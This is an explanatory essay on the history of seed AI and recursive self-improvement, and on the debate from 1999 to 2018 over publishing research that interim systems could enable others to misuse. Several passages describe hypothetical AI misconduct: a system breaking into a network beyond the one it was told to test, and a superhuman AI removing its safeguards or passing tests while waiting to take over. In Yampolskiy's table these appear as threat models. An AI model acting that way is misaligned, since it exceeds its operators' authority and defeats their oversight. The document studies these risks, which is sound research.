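# Misuse of partly developed self-improving AI, and the decision to stop publishing

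## What seed AI is and what counts as an interim stage

A seed AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) program that starts out weaker than its makers and improves its own intelligence, including its own design, until it far exceeds them. Nobody has built one that gets that far. The term dates from the late 1990s, and the argument behind it goes back at least to 1959. Most writing on the subject is about what a machine much cleverer than people would do and whether anyone could control it. A smaller body of writing is about the interim stages, when a self-improving program that can write software, find security holes or do research would be worth abusing well before it was finished. People who work toward such programs have argued since 2000 over whether to publish how the programs work.

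### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument several times, beginning in 1959 or earlier. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes the steps. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They would then spend many times as much to build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and a little more to build a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any before it. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with machines that were merely very useful, but he thought this unlikely.

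*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make. Good attached a proviso about keeping the machine under control, which many quotations omit.

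Good starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, so he needs almost no further argument to conclude that it could design a better one, but getting from there to an intelligence explosion takes more. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out what that step requires, in an argument that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) summarizes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Suppose a system AI₀ can produce a slightly more capable AI₁, which can produce AI₂, and so on. After enough generations the result is superintelligent, provided that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. That condition may not hold. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) point out in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that every improvement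 makes an AI better at finding further ones, but the easiest improvements also come first. The balance between these two effects determines how fast the AI improves (the "takeoff speed").

### Yudkowsky's seed

In his 1965 paper, Good expected people to design the first ultraintelligent machine, helped by a better theory of the brain, and machines to design the later ones. He thought the first would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by 2002 was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), proposed involving the machine in the design work much earlier. In a mailing-list message of 24 November 1999, he claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture.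 Such an AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it ran out of hardware or became clever enough to build nanotechnology. In another message that month, he said he had published the term more than eight months earlier and allowed that artificial-life researchers might have coined it separately for something else.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gave a fuller and more cautious account. He described a seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", and insisted that this is not an easy way to get intelligence out of an unintelligent program. A program with no intelligence cannot help to build itself. When an AI can first help, it will probably have to work on small parts of itself, toward simple performance measures that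 its programmers supply.

In Yudkowsky's account, a seed AI's gains go back into whatever is doing the improving, which he calls strong self-improvement. He calls human culture a case of weak self-improvement, because each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to acquire but the brains that acquire it stay roughly the same. He thought strong self-improvement might be very slow at first and might later become faster than any exponential curve.

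### Three levels of self-improvement

Plenty of ordinary software changes itself, and Yampolskiy sorts it into three levels to show how little of it resembles a seed AI.

The lowest level is self-modification, in which a program alters its own code without getting any better. Some computer viruses do this to avoid being recognized by detection software, while their underlying algorithm stays the same.

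Self-improvement is the next level up, where a program tunes itself to do its job better. A genetic algorithm does this by generating many candidate settings, scoring them against a fixed measure and keeping the best. The gains shrink over time because the program finds the easy ones first and seldom arrives at a fundamentally more capable method.

Yampolskiy's example, which he takes from Francis Heylighen, is an optimizing compiler. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a computer can run, and an optimizing compiler also makes the resulting program faster. Because a compiler is itself a program, its makers can run it on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second another 3% (these figures are illustrative, not measured), but after a few more passes it gains nothing. The total improvement roughly levels off at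 about 24%. Yudkowsky, in his own discussion of compilers, explains that the program has a limited set of rigid routines and stops improving once it has applied them everywhere they fit. Making the compiler faster lets it apply those routines sooner but does not give it new ones.

Recursive self-improvement, the top level, requires a system that gets better at improving itself. It must be able to replace its own algorithm with a quite different one several times, with each version better than the last at making the next. Extra hardware alone does not qualify. A system that buys more memory runs better but is no better at improving itself, though one that engineers a faster kind of memory might count. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example and called even the possibility unproven.

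He listed many reasons for doubt. A system would have to test intelligence above its own level, which nobody knows how to do. Small errors that do no visible harm could pile up from version to version until something breaks. As the system grew more complex, it might lose the ability to understand itself. He also sketched a proof that self-improvement is impossible. If a program cannot solve some problem, he argued, it cannot rewrite itself into a program that can, because the rewriting would be part of a solution. This last argument seems weak. It shows at most that whatever a program eventually achieves was in some sense within its reach from the start, and it puts no limit on how different next year's program may be from today's.

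This dispute matters less for misuse than one might expect, because a program that stops improving keeps the abilities it has already gained. A compiler that stalls after a 24% gain is still a better compiler. A self-improving program that stalled at the level of a skilled human intruder would never set off Good's intelligence explosion, but it could still break into computers.

### Direct and indirect improvement

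Yudkowsky's seed AI rewrites itself, which Yampolskiy calls direct recursive self-improvement. He distinguishes this from an indirect kind, in which people and AI programs, or several AI systems, build the next system together. In 2015 he thought computer scientists using steadily improving software tools were already doing a limited version of the indirect kind, but he was reluctant to call it *self*-improvement because the scientists were not getting any smarter.

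Today's systems belong on the indirect side. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* says the delegated work includes coding, debugging and technical research, and that, according to Anthropic, humans still drive the development of its models. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and writes, "We are not there yet".

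Other writers use the phrase more loosely, which causes a lot of confusion. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026) it covers any process in which AI helps with its own research and development and the improved AI then helps more. The improvement can come through better code and chip designs, through data, or through many AI agents that divide the work among them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes a loop that can involve people, AI agents, automated tests and computing infrastructure, so no single program has to rewrite itself. But it also requires the improvements from one cycle to add to the capacity for further improvement, a condition that the looser usage tends to omit. A growing AI share of the work is not enough to meet this condition, and a better component does not always make the whole system better at research.

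The same phrase can therefore describe a company that has AI write much of its code and a machine that nobody has yet built. Here it means a process in which each improved version of an AI is better at making the next improvement, with or without people in the loop. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, sorts them partly by how closed the loop is, from those with a human in it to those with none. It finds that bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves within limits and people can check the result, is already industrial practice. Open-ended self-improvement still faces limits in every respect that anyone can measure, including computing power and the tendency of some self-training systems to degrade.

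### Interim stages and full capability

A self-improving system reaches full capability when it improves itself without human help and exceeds human experts generally. An interim stage is any earlier version that is useful in the world.

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper roughly divides the long development of a seed AI into "epochs" according to how much of the work the AI does. At first, a programmer with the AI does no better than a programmer with an ordinary optimizing compiler. Later the AI can improve a handful of its own components, though this is mostly useful as a sign of progress. It then takes over a significant part of the work while the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all the advance, which sounds much like Anthropic's description of itself in 2026. After that, the AI makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but less well. The later epochs are parity with the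 programmers, superiority to them, and what Yudkowsky calls open-ended self-improvement, where progress can continue without programmers. He wrote that nobody had any idea where that last point lies.

These epochs measure how much the AI contributes to its own development, and its usefulness to criminals could grow at a different rate. A system that contributes almost nothing to its successor might still write convincing fraudulent letters in forty languages. An interim system's abilities are also likely to be uneven. Yudkowsky expected that an AI with a built-in sense for code, comparable to human vision, might beat people at programming before it matched their general intelligence. If he was right, a self-improving system would be good at programming early on. Its makers need that skill to build the next version, and breaking into computers requires much the same skill.

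An interim stage may also last a long time. Improvement may stall, as it does for the compiler, or the builders may pause it on purpose. Yampolskiy would like to program a seed AI to improve up to a certain level and then wait for instructions, and he lists whether this is possible as a question to investigate. There is also a commercial reason to use an unfinished system. Yampolskiy reports J. Storrs Hall's view that an AI would do better to earn money with useful work and buy improved hardware or software than to improve itself directly, since it could not compete with a company like Intel at making chips. On that view, a self-improving system would do paid work during its interim stage, with customers, staff and a network connection.

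### Who causes the harm, and how they get the system

An interim system can do damage through a person's misuse, its own conduct or its builders' mistakes. Suppose a company has one that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. If an employee uses it to break into a bank and empty the accounts, that is misuse, because a person intended the harm. If the company asks it to test one network and it breaks into another to help finish the job, the system has acted against its operators' wishes. If engineers forget to disconnect a practice exercise from the live internet, the system may attack a real firm while doing what they asked, and the fault is theirs.

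The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Tighter control over who may use the system helps against theft by an employee, but not against a system that strays into the wrong network. Builders need alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) or some means of containment to address the second problem. Isolation would help against careless engineering, but Yampolskiy leaves open whether a self-improving system could improve in isolation or would need the internet, people and other outside sources.

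The early literature is mostly about systems that act against people's wishes. In 1999 Yudkowsky dismissed the fear that a seed AI would turn on humanity, but by 2010 he and his colleagues were warning that advanced AIs could cause human extinction out of indifference, by putting the resources people live on to other uses. These writers hardly discussed misuse by an ill-intentioned owner or thief, and largely left others to raise that question. The closest Good came was in 1962, when he wished for a single machine under United Nations control, but his reason was that rival machines might come into conflict.

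If the builders have not released an interim system, a person who wants to misuse it must be an insider, steal it or rebuild it. Insiders include employees and contractors, as well as owners and managers, who may not need anyone's permission.

What a thief has to take depends on the system. For the program that Yudkowsky described in 1999, it would be the source code. For a current AI model, it is chiefly the model weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable computers. But if improvement is indirect, the thief does not get most of the improvement loop. The stolen copy keeps the abilities it had on the day of the theft unless the thief can supply the researchers, tests and computing power for another round of improvement.

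Someone can rebuild the system from papers, published code or a good enough account of what succeeded. This takes skill and money, possibly a great deal of both, but no contact with the original builders. It also gives the copier the method, which stealing the weights may not, and so a chance to keep improving the system.

A decision not to publish directly hinders only people who would have to rebuild the system. An employee with a login does not need the paper, and neither does a thief who already has the weights. Secrecy may still affect insiders and thieves indirectly. It could reduce theft, because fewer outsiders would learn that there is something worth stealing, but it could also leave fewer outsiders in a position to notice what insiders are doing with the system.

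## Open source or secrecy: the first seed AI projects, 2000 to 2012

Around 2000, people who wanted to build a seed AI discussed their plans on two public mailing lists. The Extropians list attracted enthusiasts for using technology to extend human life and abilities, and SL4 was for people who already took superhuman intelligence seriously. When people on these lists argued about publishing, they mostly argued about whether it would help get the work done. They worried less often about what readers might do with the results, and those worries were mostly about careless builders rather than criminals.

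### An open-source seed AI

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed creating a smarter-than-human AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules), which he thought was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He also thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build, so he planned to share the work. The core design would be open source, meaning that anyone could read, use and improve the code, as with the Linux operating system.

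He thought that every good idea creates more work for a closed project, whereas in an open project it attracts more programmers. Because he did not want to rely on volunteers alone, he planned for early versions of the AI to help companies write and debug software. Companies that saved money this way would have a reason to invest in improving the AI.

So the plan depended on giving the interim stages to everyone. Yudkowsky hoped the first version, Chrystalyn, would be able to spot bugs. A later stage would turn machine code, the raw instructions a computer runs, back into source code that people can read. Programs around the world would use a "Planetary AI Pool" to trade the improvements they found.

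All of this would have been useful to an intruder. Some bugs are security holes, and a program that reads machine code can search for them in commercial software whose makers never released the source. The intruder would also have kept receiving everyone else's improvements through the pool, unlike a thief with one stolen copy. Yudkowsky worried instead that the pool might conceivably start a runaway improvement, or else run out of easy gains in two days and lose its commercial appeal.

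He did plan for secrecy, but its purpose was to protect the project. If governments banned AI research, contributors would submit encrypted code anonymously, and the project would keep copies offshore and be prepared to move to Australia or China. When the final program was ready, the team would quietly rent a supercomputer to run it.

### Closing the project

Yudkowsky dropped the open-source plan after he and others set up the Singularity Institute in July 2000. In a note added to the plan, he explained that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private team to build one with fewer resources than he had expected. If seed AI proved harder to build, the old plan would still be a fallback.

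In a message that another subscriber quoted on the Extropians list in April 2001, Adrian Tymes told Yudkowsky that he should publish notes detailed enough for someone else to build the system. Tymes called this "a practical prerequisite" for building it at all. He argued that one person working alone would never finish, and that a designer who keeps everything in his head can wrongly believe the design is complete. Tymes himself had once noticed flaws in a plasma engine calculator only after posting it. His argument did not address how a stranger might misuse such detailed notes.

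In July 2001 a subscriber using the name Reason asked why the institute had no project on SourceForge, a site where volunteers write software together. Yudkowsky replied that open source works best when people already understand what they are building, as with Linux, which was not the first version of Unix. He said it also needs a running program that does something impressive, and an AI might require a lot of code before it did anything. Finally, he said open source suits loosely connected teams, while an AI would probably need a very close one, especially at the start.

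Reason replied that at least 80% of the programming time in any project goes into filling in parts already specified and prototyped, so the institute could design a framework and let volunteers write the components. Yudkowsky doubted that a mind would divide so neatly into components. He said a part-time volunteer might take on an isolated piece, but as part of "a closed-source project". He was still willing to open-source tools. Eleven days after his first reply, the institute launched development of Flare, a programming language from his original plan, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

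None of Yudkowsky's reasons involved misuse, although the subject had come up on SL4 the previous autumn. In October 2000 someone asked Ben Goertzel, whose company was building a commercial AI system called Webmind, whether he worried about evil or shortsighted uses of AI, especially open-source AI. Goertzel answered that he wasn't very worried about AI turning evil on its own, but he did worry about "evil humans using AI in evil ways".

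Goertzel attached an excerpt from his forthcoming book about what would happen if somebody released a selfish Webmind into a community of cooperative ones. The selfish program would have an advantage, other people would introduce more like it, and the cooperation would collapse. A global authority could in theory let only cooperative programs onto the internet, but Goertzel thought this would never work because nobody owns the internet. The only other remedy he saw was for cooperative programs to shun selfish ones, and he expected the selfish ones to learn to disguise themselves. He did not say whether he would keep the code secret.

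Brian Atkins, the Singularity Institute's director, forwarded this message to the Extropians list, where he was arguing with Eugene Leitl. Somewhat to his own surprise, Leitl had come round to the idea of temporarily giving up dangerous research. Atkins objected that no "Turing Police" existed to enforce this. Leitl thought that perhaps such a force should exist, though he did not expect the threat to become relevant for another two or three decades.

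### Sandberg's threshold argument

In August 2003 the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg used the Extropians list to try to work out who should publish and who should keep quiet. He began with three yes-or-no questions. Can an AI improve itself rapidly? Does a project have to pass a high threshold of complexity before this begins, or just find the right small seed? Would the resulting AI change the world a great deal? Partway through, he changed the third question to how much power people believe the AI has, since policy depends on belief.

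The answers produce eight scenarios. In four of them, rapid self-improvement is impossible because general intelligence is too messy. Sandberg thought these four were real possibilities but set them aside.

If rapid self-improvement is possible and the threshold is low, a small group that is smart or lucky enough can start it. A huge government project has an advantage but may still lose. Sandberg wrote "Expect marines kicking in doors," predicting that once policymakers believe this and believe the AI would be powerful, they will treat amateur AI researchers like people making biological weapons at home.

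If the threshold is high, amateurs are unlikely to succeed and governments can leave them alone. The race is then between efforts on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Governments might prefer to have a single international project and discourage others, as the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had proposed for nanotechnology.

Sandberg then asked what believers in seed AI should do. If the threshold is low, he answered, convincing the public makes sense only for those who would welcome the raids. People who trust themselves to do it right should work in secret and try to be first. People who think AI will almost certainly be safe should either work in secret or spread the source code to speed up development. If the threshold is high, people who expect to join the big project should go public, while those who distrust it should keep quiet. Spreading the source code would not matter much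 either way, except that knowledgeable readers might offer useful criticism.

He concluded that people who believed in seed AI would generally keep quiet, and that some were probably already working on it in cellars. He added that he would be "seriously worried" if he believed in a low threshold.

Sandberg's advice about publishing source code when the threshold is high fails if a partial system is already useful to an attacker. His threshold is the effort needed to start rapid self-improvement, but an attacker only needs what the current version can do. Suppose that full capability would take a thousand researchers ten years, and that after four years their program finds security holes better than most professionals do. Sandberg's reasoning implies that they could publish this version without much consequence because no amateur could finish it, but an amateur could use the unfinished program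 to break into a hospital's computers.

A high threshold may even make misuse more likely, because it probably means a longer interim stage with more versions to copy. With a low threshold and a very fast takeoff, there might be no time for misuse. So the risk of misuse gives the most reason for secrecy in roughly the cases where Sandberg thought releasing the code mattered least. The risk also exists in some of the scenarios he set aside, such as incremental development with no takeoff.

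This does not mean that the thousand researchers should keep their code secret. Their program might need computers that no amateur can afford, and the owners of vulnerable software could use it to find and repair the holes first. Whether to publish depends on what the partial system can do, what it costs to run and how quickly defenders can respond, none of which can be determined from the threshold alone.

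### The Eurisko dispute

In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a partly self-improving program that learned new heuristics (rules of thumb for solving problems). It reportedly won a wargame championship and designed good integrated circuits. Lenat never released the source code, despite requests. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI and wrote that, if its code were available, a thousand programmers would be playing with it. He wanted an open-source program to match and exceed Eurisko.

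*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposed much the same thing. Its author found it laughable that nobody had reproduced such an important result in almost thirty years, and wondered whether the result was real. One commenter, evidently Yudkowsky since others call him "Eliezer", was now glad that Lenat had not published the code. He thought anyone who rewrote the program would not be helping humanity.

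Yudkowsky objected to Eurisko's method, which was to throw together whatever worked. He argued that building an AI that stays safe while it rewrites itself requires a precise theory of the intelligence doing the rewriting. He did not claim that Eurisko itself could take over the world, but he considered it a first step on a path that leads, if people follow it far enough, to "shattered planets". When somebody asked whether AI was really so easy, one answer was that anything even slightly more impressive than earlier programs had some chance of going badly wrong, and that nobody knew how many steps remained.

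One critic called this "security by obscurity", the engineers' term for protecting a system only by hiding how it works. The critic argued that a rogue might outsmart mainstream researchers who had been kept ignorant, so it would be better for the "good guys" to know as much as the "bad guys" and have countermeasures ready. The critic conceded that this dismissal might be too trite, but it does address deliberate misuse, which most of the thread ignores.

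Another commenter suggested limiting a self-improving program to mathematics, where it could safely prove theorems. Someone replied that as knowledge of how it worked spread, others would adapt it to less restricted purposes and would have a large incentive to do so. This is similar to the problem of someone copying an interim system. The proposer answered that the same objection would rule out working on, or even talking about, any kind of AI. That answer goes too far, because some methods would help a copier more than others, but it is hard for anyone who wants to withhold dangerous research to decide how much to withhold.

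A commenter called rwallace thought the fear of AI was itself the danger. Humanity needs better software to cope with complex problems, he argued, and has a limited time in which to develop it before its resources or its luck run out. A young researcher might have learned something crucial by rewriting Eurisko but been frightened off into making video games. An opponent broke this case into six claims, gave each a probability and multiplied them:

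0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 1 in 50,000

His guess of 0.01 for the chance that fear of unfriendly AI would seriously disrupt progress lowers the result more than any other number. None of the six numbers is based on data. He also did not multiply the probabilities for the rival scenario, in which a rewritten Eurisko leads to disaster, though that scenario also requires several things to go wrong.

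Other commenters questioned whether Eurisko had ever achieved much. Only Lenat had seen the code, and one commenter suspected that the program was a "mechanical Turk", after the eighteenth-century chess automaton with a man hidden inside. This is a difficulty for people who favour secrecy, because outsiders could not tell whether Lenat was withholding a dangerous method or an exaggerated one.

Lenat's silence seems to have made his program harder to copy. A reader who spent half an hour with his most detailed papers still could not identify the program's main loop and concluded that rewriting it would be "a big creative endeavor". Lenat probably did not intend his silence as a safety measure, and even Yudkowsky doubted that the danger had motivated him.

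### Hibbard and Goertzel on openness

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was more concerned about what the owners of an AI might do with it. In his 2008 workshop paper *Open Source AI*, he warned that AI could enable a small group to take dictatorial control over everyone else. He compared the builders of superhuman AI to elected officials and company directors, who act on other people's behalf and may be tempted to serve themselves. The usual protection is to let people see what their agents are doing. Hibbard wanted the law to recognize AI builders as agents of all humanity and to require their designs to be open.

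Hibbard also hoped that openness would help people catch mistakes. Yudkowsky was trying to find a way to prove that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed. Hibbard thought this impossible, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, and nobody can prove what it will achieve there. He thought the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to check the design for flaws. Publishing would help even if a proof were possible, he pointed out, because that is how mathematicians find errors in proofs.

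Hibbard acknowledged that malicious and incompetent people might use an open design to build harmful AIs, but he expected benign builders to outcompete them and their good AIs to keep the bad ones in check. He thought progress would be gradual up to human level, and that years or even decades might then pass before an explosive increase in intelligence, because a new mind has to learn from experience. This would give democratic governments, with their much greater resources, time to win.

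He also conceded that humanity had arguably benefited from secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons, but he thought AI was different. Leaders have reasons not to use those weapons, because they would destroy productive capacity and lose their legitimacy. Using AI selfishly would make them more powerful, and they could use it to stop anyone else from building their own.

Hibbard's point about leaders seems right, and secrecy makes the problem worse because outsiders cannot check what insiders do. He is less convincing about malicious outsiders. If a government won the race to superhuman AI in 2040, that would not help a bank robbed with a much weaker AI in 2025. The slow progress that Hibbard found reassuring would give thieves more time to use weaker systems. He supported his case with his own experience of publishing open-source software for three-dimensional visualization, whose users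 were generous and helpful. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal, and visualization software is also of little use to criminals.

Hibbard had earlier argued with the Singularity Institute on SL4 about regulation and democracy. In *SIAI critique*, his page on the dispute, he recalls that Goertzel thought a key difference between the two sides was how quickly they expected the singularity (the runaway growth of machine intelligence) to develop. This speed also matters for publishing, because Hibbard's open design protects the public only if people have time to study it and act on what they find. A takeoff lasting a few days would not give them that time.

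Although Goertzel worried about evil humans, he went on to support open development. He became the institute's director of research in early 2007, and Hibbard reports that under him it sponsored OpenCog, an open-source AI project. In 2001, the institute had thought that an AI was the wrong kind of thing to open-source. Goertzel still disagreed with his colleagues about the danger, and in 2010 he wrote the essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

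By 2012 some people doubted that discoverers should publish anything at all. In an online exchange that year, one participant hoped that researchers who saw signs of a breakthrough would stop, assess it and build in safety features before going on, and above all that they would not publish in a way that let more reckless groups copy them. Withholding publication goes further than keeping source code private, because skilled outsiders may still work out how a released program operates from its machine code. A company that releases nothing has some chance of real secrecy, though not much if many people are involved.

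Others in the exchange objected that nobody trusts or helps a secretive project. One expected armed forces and very large companies to be the strongest supporters of closed AI, and compared closed AI to governments' attempts to keep encryption from ordinary citizens. This person argued that such attempts eventually fail but slow other people down in the meantime, which benefits whoever already has the technology.

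### What Yudkowsky held back

It is hard to find a seed AI researcher from these years who said they stopped publishing because a partly developed system could be misused. Someone may have said so, on the SL4 mailing list or elsewhere, and anyone who stopped for that reason might not have wanted to announce it.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky came close to withholding research to prevent misuse. He described a stage of "ubiquitous AI", before full capability, at which most programming would consist of telling an AI in plain language what one wants. He thought this could be "nearly as bad as nanotechnology" but declined to say how, because publicly listing all the ways something can go wrong does not necessarily help. He may have had misuse in mind, but he may also have meant economic disruption, since in the same passage he called the stage destabilizing and hoped that it would wait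 until the economy was ready. He was also withholding a list of dangers rather than a technical result. He believed that suppressing the technology would only do more damage, though he saw no need to help it along.

He held back technical details about Flare in the same document, but for a different reason. He worried that somebody might release a crippled version and spoil its reception. He had no such worry about his AI designs, because he wrote that anyone bright enough to build part of one without his help would be bright enough to do their own "navigation", his word for planning a route to superhuman AI. This assumption was optimistic, since plenty of people clever enough to write a computer virus have released one.

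He had become more guarded by the time of the Eurisko dispute. In that thread he explained that he did not discuss the "danger paths" to AI until someone he could influence started to advocate them, because "plenty of idiots" would treat his warning as instructions. He was afraid of people who would start something they could not control. His institute, by then called MIRI, did not become known for keeping its research private until 2018, when Axios published *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*.

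## How an unfinished self-improving system could be misused: the analysis of 2015 to 2018

Yudkowsky preferred not to list publicly the ways AI could go wrong. Between 2015 and 2018, a few other researchers published long lists that included people deliberately using AI to do harm. They mostly had superhuman systems in mind, and some of their scenarios are closer to science fiction than to engineering, but they supplied much of the argument for worrying about unfinished systems.

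### Yampolskiy's taxonomy

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classified the ways an AI might become dangerous, and believed he was the first to do so systematically. He asked whether the danger arises before or after deployment (when people start using the system) and what causes it. The cause may be a person's deliberate act, a person's mistake, the system's surroundings, or the system itself as it changes its own code. The two times and four causes give eight combinations.

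| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acts on purpose | A criminal builds a harmful system, or hackers steal or alter unfinished code | Someone hacks a safe system or orders it to do harm |
| Someone makes a mistake | Designers give the system the wrong goals | The system misunderstands a command, or a user gives a foolish one |
| Surroundings | People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A cosmic ray changes a crucial bit in the hardware |
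| The system itself | A seed AI develops its own goals as it improves | A superhuman AI removes its safeguards, or passes every test while it waits to take over |

Yampolskiy argued that deliberately malevolent AI is the most important problem in AI safety, although most researchers were working on design mistakes. Someone who sets out to build a harmful AI can also include every other kind of fault. A system built to be dangerous also isn't covered by a common objection from critics of AI safety research, that the predicted dangers were side effects of particular designs and might never appear. These are good reasons to think that a malevolent AI would be especially bad, but they don't show how likely anyone is to build one.

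Several of his deliberate cases require only an unfinished or quite limited system. A programmer, a tester or even a janitor with access could sabotage software during development. He noted that hackers and intelligence agencies commonly get into unfinished projects and change or steal the source code. He also cited a program that made illegal purchases from hidden sites on the internet. He thought similar software, "with even limited intelligence", could run illegal markets, trade on inside information or break into computers, and that criminals might use it to avoid legal responsibility.

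A thief might not have to change much. Yampolskiy expected AI to become an off-the-shelf product, and the buyer would only have to add goals. Even if the goals are built in, a tiny change may be enough. Suppose a system looks for ways to reduce the number of cancer cases. If a hacker reverses one plus or minus sign in the formula that scores its results, the system will look for ways to increase them.

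The distinction between before and after deployment does not suit a self-improving AI, which works on itself from the beginning. Yampolskiy noticed this when he reached the last of his eight combinations, and suggested that it might make more sense to divide the life of such a system at the point where it achieves advanced capabilities, meaning human-level intelligence or better. But he suggested this only for dangers that the system itself causes, and then wrote only about what happens after that point. Applying the same division to deliberate harm would add an entry to the table that Yampolskiy did not write, for people who abuse a self-improving system before it reaches advanced capability.

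### Who would want a malevolent AI

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and organizations that might try to create a malevolent AI. They include armed forces, governments, corporations that want a monopoly, hackers, criminals and doomsday cults. The list also includes unethical AI safety researchers, who might build a dangerous system to justify their funding.

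They mostly discuss the misuse of a superintelligence, but many of the people on their list could achieve their aims with a much weaker system. A cult that wants to end the world may need an extremely powerful system, whereas a hacker who wants to steal data needs only one that is slightly better than the victim's defences. Of the groups on the list, armed forces, governments and large corporations might have a capable system first, because they can afford to build their own instead of stealing or copying one.

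Yampolskiy and Pistono, an independent researcher, justified writing about this by comparing it to computer security, where researchers publish methods of attack as well as defence. Hundreds of papers had proposed ways to make AI safe, but Pistono and Yampolskiy knew of nothing published on how to design a malevolent AI. They thought that people trying to prevent such an AI would benefit from the information. They still withheld any details that were useful to malefactors, not obvious and not quickly fixable.

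Under this rule, they could publish a useful and non-obvious method of attack if somebody could soon fix the weakness. This resembles the usual practice in computer security, where a researcher can report a hole to the software's maker, who can then issue a patch. It is less clear who would issue a patch for a recipe for harmful AI. Most of the serious cases probably could not be fixed quickly, so the rule may mean keeping most of them secret. The two published only general observations, such as that reversing the standard safety advice would often produce a dangerous system.

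They did not favour secrecy as such. They considered closed source code a key ingredient of malevolent AI, intended or not, because it lets a group work without outside scrutiny. But they acknowledged that open code might help people who could not build an AI themselves to turn a safe one into a harmful one. They thought the people fixing such problems would arguably outnumber those exploiting them, but admitted they did not know the solution. They ended by asking other researchers to look for specific problems of this kind and to publish the remedy before the problematic code.

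### Turchin's levels of self-improvement

Neither paper explains how a system could become formidable if its self-improvement never really takes off. Turchin (2018) offered an explanation in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, which divides self-improvement into four levels, each with several sublevels.

At the hardware level, an AI gets more computers, faster ones or chips designed for its kind of work. At the level of learning, it acquires knowledge by taking in data, practising or playing against copies of itself, and its structure changes little. At the level of code, changes range from the small optimizations a compiler makes to replacing the AI's main algorithm. Finally, an AI might change its goals. It might find better intermediate goals that serve the same final goal, but a change at this level can also alter what the AI is trying to do.

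Turchin expected the returns at each level to shrink quickly, as they do for the compiler. He claimed that an AI could nevertheless reach a "mild form of superintelligence" without recursion, because gains at different levels may multiply. A program that is twice as efficient, running on a computer that is twice as fast, gets through four times as much work. Turchin counted about 30 sublevels. If each one yields a single doubling and then nothing more, the total improvement is

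2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion

An AI that began at the level of one person would then equal a billion people. He thought this would exceed humanity's combined intelligence, since most people are not scientists.

This number is not very reliable. Turchin might have listed 20 sublevels or 40, and each additional one doubles the answer. Some of the gains probably overlap. Also, an AI that does a billion times as much work is not a billion times as clever. Turchin's discussion implies this, since he insists that no single number can measure intelligence.

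A system could be misused after far fewer than 30 doublings. Five would make it 32 times as productive, and ten about a thousand times. Turchin guessed that a combination of easy improvements could raise an early system's performance by a factor of 10 to 1,000 while its makers still had it confined. If the system could already program competently, a thousandfold gain would let it search a thousand times as much software for security holes, even if it became no more intelligent.

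His best evidence that an AI can improve a lot without recursive self-improvement is AlphaZero, a game-playing program made by DeepMind. AlphaZero surpassed the best human players after several hours of playing against itself. It got much better at the games but no better at designing game-playing programs.

### Why steal an unfinished system?

Someone could therefore profit from a self-improving system long before it was finished, and might prefer a version that its makers consider unfit for sale. Turchin compares two AIs with about the same average performance. One completes all ten of its tasks at difficulty 100, while the other completes nine out of ten at difficulty 110 and fails badly at the last. He would put the first in a self-driving car and use the second for scientific research, where peak performance matters more.

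A brilliant but unreliable system would suit many criminals. A hospital cannot use software that makes a terrible mistake one time in ten, but a thief who attacks a thousand companies can succeed even if most of the attacks fail. If a company keeps such a system in the laboratory until it works properly, the unfinished version might be very useful to someone who steals it, even though it is of little use to customers.

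A stolen system could also help the thief build a better one. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind on the risk that people will obtain powerful models unsafely by misusing models that can speed up AI progress. The thief would still need computers and some expertise, but less expertise if the system does much of the research.

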